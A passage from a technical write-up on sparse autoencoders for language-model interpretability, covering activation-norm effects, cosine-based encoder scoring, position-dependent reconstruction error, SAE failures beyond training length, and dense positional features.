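The methods differ little except in Qwen, where scaling each token's activation to unit norm made both measures clearly worse. This is probably because training on unit-norm activations gives a 1% error the same weight on every token. If a token's original norm is 100 times the usual one, a 1% error is as large as an entire ordinary activation once the SAE's output is scaled back up.

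Whitening did about as well as bypass in Qwen, although it made the total FVU 2.4 times as high as in the standard SAE. Whitening reduces the variance along PC1 before training, so the SAE reconstructs PC1 less precisely, and roughly three quarters of the remaining error in the original units is along PC1. The model's loss still improved, so comparing only total FVU would have led to choosing the wrong method. The improvement suggests that small errors along PC1 did less harm than the errors whitening removed.

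None of these methods addresses how the encoder chooses features. In a standard SAE, a feature's score is the inner product of the activation with the feature's encoder weights, so it grows with the activation's norm. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replace it with

e^b · ‖x‖^a · cos(x, w) + c

where x is the activation after centring and w is the feature's encoder direction. With a = 1, this is the usual inner product up to a constant factor. With a = 0, it depends only on direction. Training chooses a, and in one version each feature has its own value.

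The SAEs had 65,536 features and were trained on layer 18 activations of Qwen3-8B from 500 million tokens. The learned a was 0.26 when all features shared it and averaged 0.08 when each feature had its own, with no feature above 0.5. FVU was 0.23 with either kind of scoring, and the SAEs preserved the model's predictions about equally well. But the average accuracy of single-feature probes across eight datasets rose from 66.7% to 81.3%.

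Most of the improvement came from features that the standard SAE lacked. When Naihin and Stambler restricted both SAEs to the features they shared, the difference fell from about 15 points to 2. Among the features found only in the standard SAE, 86% of activity was on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. First tokens make up far less than a quarter of the data, so this effect involves ordinary differences in norm as well as extreme activations.

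Naihin and Stambler also report that the standard SAE's reconstructions of these high-norm tokens are on average 9.5 times as long as the original activations. This is hard to reconcile with an overall FVU of 0.23, since errors of that size throughout the quarter of tokens with the highest norms would push the FVU far above 1. The two figures may come from different tokens or different ways of averaging. The probe results don't depend on the 9.5 figure.

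The standard SAE scored 3.5 points higher on sentiment than the SAE with cosine scoring, and cosine scoring gained only 3.4 points in Gemma-2-2B. Cosine scoring also lost its advantage in deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling. It doesn't remove position signals from the activation's direction, so an analyst still has to check for features that encode position.

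### Reconstruction error along the text

Gao and colleagues had already noticed in 2024 that reconstruction error depends on position. In GPT-2, their normalized error was very low for the first token and increased for later tokens. They suggested that activations later in a text contain more features. The Gemma Scope errors described earlier also rise with position, so the pattern isn't limited to GPT-2.

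The first token had a low relative error, but in layers where its norm is more than ten times the usual norm, replacing its activation with the SAE's reconstruction damaged the model's predictions more than doing so at other positions. A small relative error in a very long vector can still be large in absolute terms, and the first token affects every later one. Gao and colleagues proposed that the large activation mainly serves attention from later tokens, and later work on attention sinks supports this.

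An average over all positions hides both effects. An analyst should plot the reconstruction error by position and measure how much the model's loss rises when SAE reconstructions replace only the first token's activations, and separately when they replace only the other tokens' activations.

### SAEs on texts longer than their training texts

The input to GPT-2's first layer is the sum of a token embedding and a position vector, so researchers can compute an SAE's features for every combination of token and position. In one SAE with 24,576 features, trained on texts of 128 tokens, only about 50 features responded mainly to position. Most of them covered a range of neighbouring positions. Neighbouring position vectors are nearly the same, so a separate feature for each position would be wasteful.

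Beyond position 128, this SAE's reconstruction error was larger than the error from a random vector of similar length. Features that had learned to recognize early positions became active again at late ones. Features for particular tokens also failed. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" became active on the fragment "leep" late in the text.

The SAE was never trained on the later position vectors. Its encoder still computes a score for every feature from them, and some scores are high by accident. These activations interfere with the features for the token itself. An analyst who didn't know the training length could mistake the arrow feature for one with several meanings.

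The same researchers saw no such failure in SAEs for Pythia, which uses rotary encoding. The failure may not be general even in GPT-2. Gao and colleagues trained their layer 8 SAEs on texts of 64 tokens, but Delisle and Tan tested two of them on texts of up to 128 tokens and found overall FVUs of only 0.15 and 0.18. Position dominates the activations less at layer 8, and the overall figures could be low even if the error was higher on the later tokens.

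Position means in rotary models can also change rapidly beyond the length of the model's own training texts, so rotary encoding doesn't guarantee that an SAE will work on longer texts. Before applying an SAE to longer texts, an analyst should plot its error past the training length. If the error jumps, briefly training the SAE further on longer texts might fix it.

### Features that are active on many tokens

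In deeper layers, position often appears in features that are active on a large share of tokens. Gao and colleagues examined the most frequently active features in several SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2. The top two were the same in every SAE. One was active on about 40% of tokens and became more active later in the text. The other was active on about 35% and was more active early in the text, except at the first position. The third responded strongly to the first token, with a value usually between 14.6 and 14.8, and weakly to many unrelated tokens.

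The weak activity is probably interference, as Gao and colleagues suggest. Because of it, a list of the tokens that activate this feature would mostly contain tokens unrelated to the feature's main role. An analyst should therefore examine a feature's strongest activations separately from its weak ones.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma Scope SAEs for positional features, considering only features active on more than 10% of tokens. Using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, they computed how strongly each activation pointed along a feature's direction and correlated this value with the token's distance from the start of the text, the last line break and the last period. They called a feature positional if any of these rank correlations exceeded 0.4 in magnitude.

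Features that track distance from the start of the text appeared throughout the model, while paragraph and sentence features appeared mostly before layer 10. Adding extra line breaks for formatting didn't reset one paragraph feature, so it seems to follow actual paragraphs rather than the line-break token. Sentence and paragraph features were hard to separate because line breaks and periods often occur together.

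Per-position centring leaves much of the signal for distance within a sentence or paragraph intact, because sentences and paragraphs start at different indices in different texts.

### Artefacts or real features

Some researchers regard frequently active features as a failure of training, since an SAE is meant to learn rarely active features. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B by removing the subspace spanned by the frequently active features from the activations and training a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer frequently active features. Removing a subspace spanned by the same number of rarely active features didn't have this effect.

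This is good evidence that the frequently active features reflect something in the activations. It is less direct evidence about position features, because layer 25 is the last layer, where many of the frequently active features relate to the model's output instead. The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses each direction, or that the SAE has divided the subspace correctly. Many of the features form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so the SAE uses two features to represent one line. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that the learned directions may be mixtures of the real ones, and they could explain fewer than half of the frequently active features.

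A signal can therefore be real even if the individual features that represent it are partly arbitrary. PC1 is the clearest example, since deleting it badly damages some models, yet different runs rebuild it from different features. Similarly, the position vectors at GPT-2's input certainly affect the model's computation, but the boundaries between the roughly 50 ranges that the position features cover probably depend on the SAE's size and training. The features for sentences and paragraphs are the most likely to correspond to something the model computes, since they follow the structure of the text and not just the token index, but the evidence for them is mainly correlational.

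An analyst can plot a feature's average activity by token index and by distance from the last sentence and paragraph boundary, then repeat the plot on shuffled text. They should also check whether the feature, or at least its subspace, appears again in another training run. To find out whether the model uses the signal, they need to change it while the model runs. Preferably, they would replace it with a value from the same position in another text, because setting a single feature to zero can disrupt its cancellation with other features.
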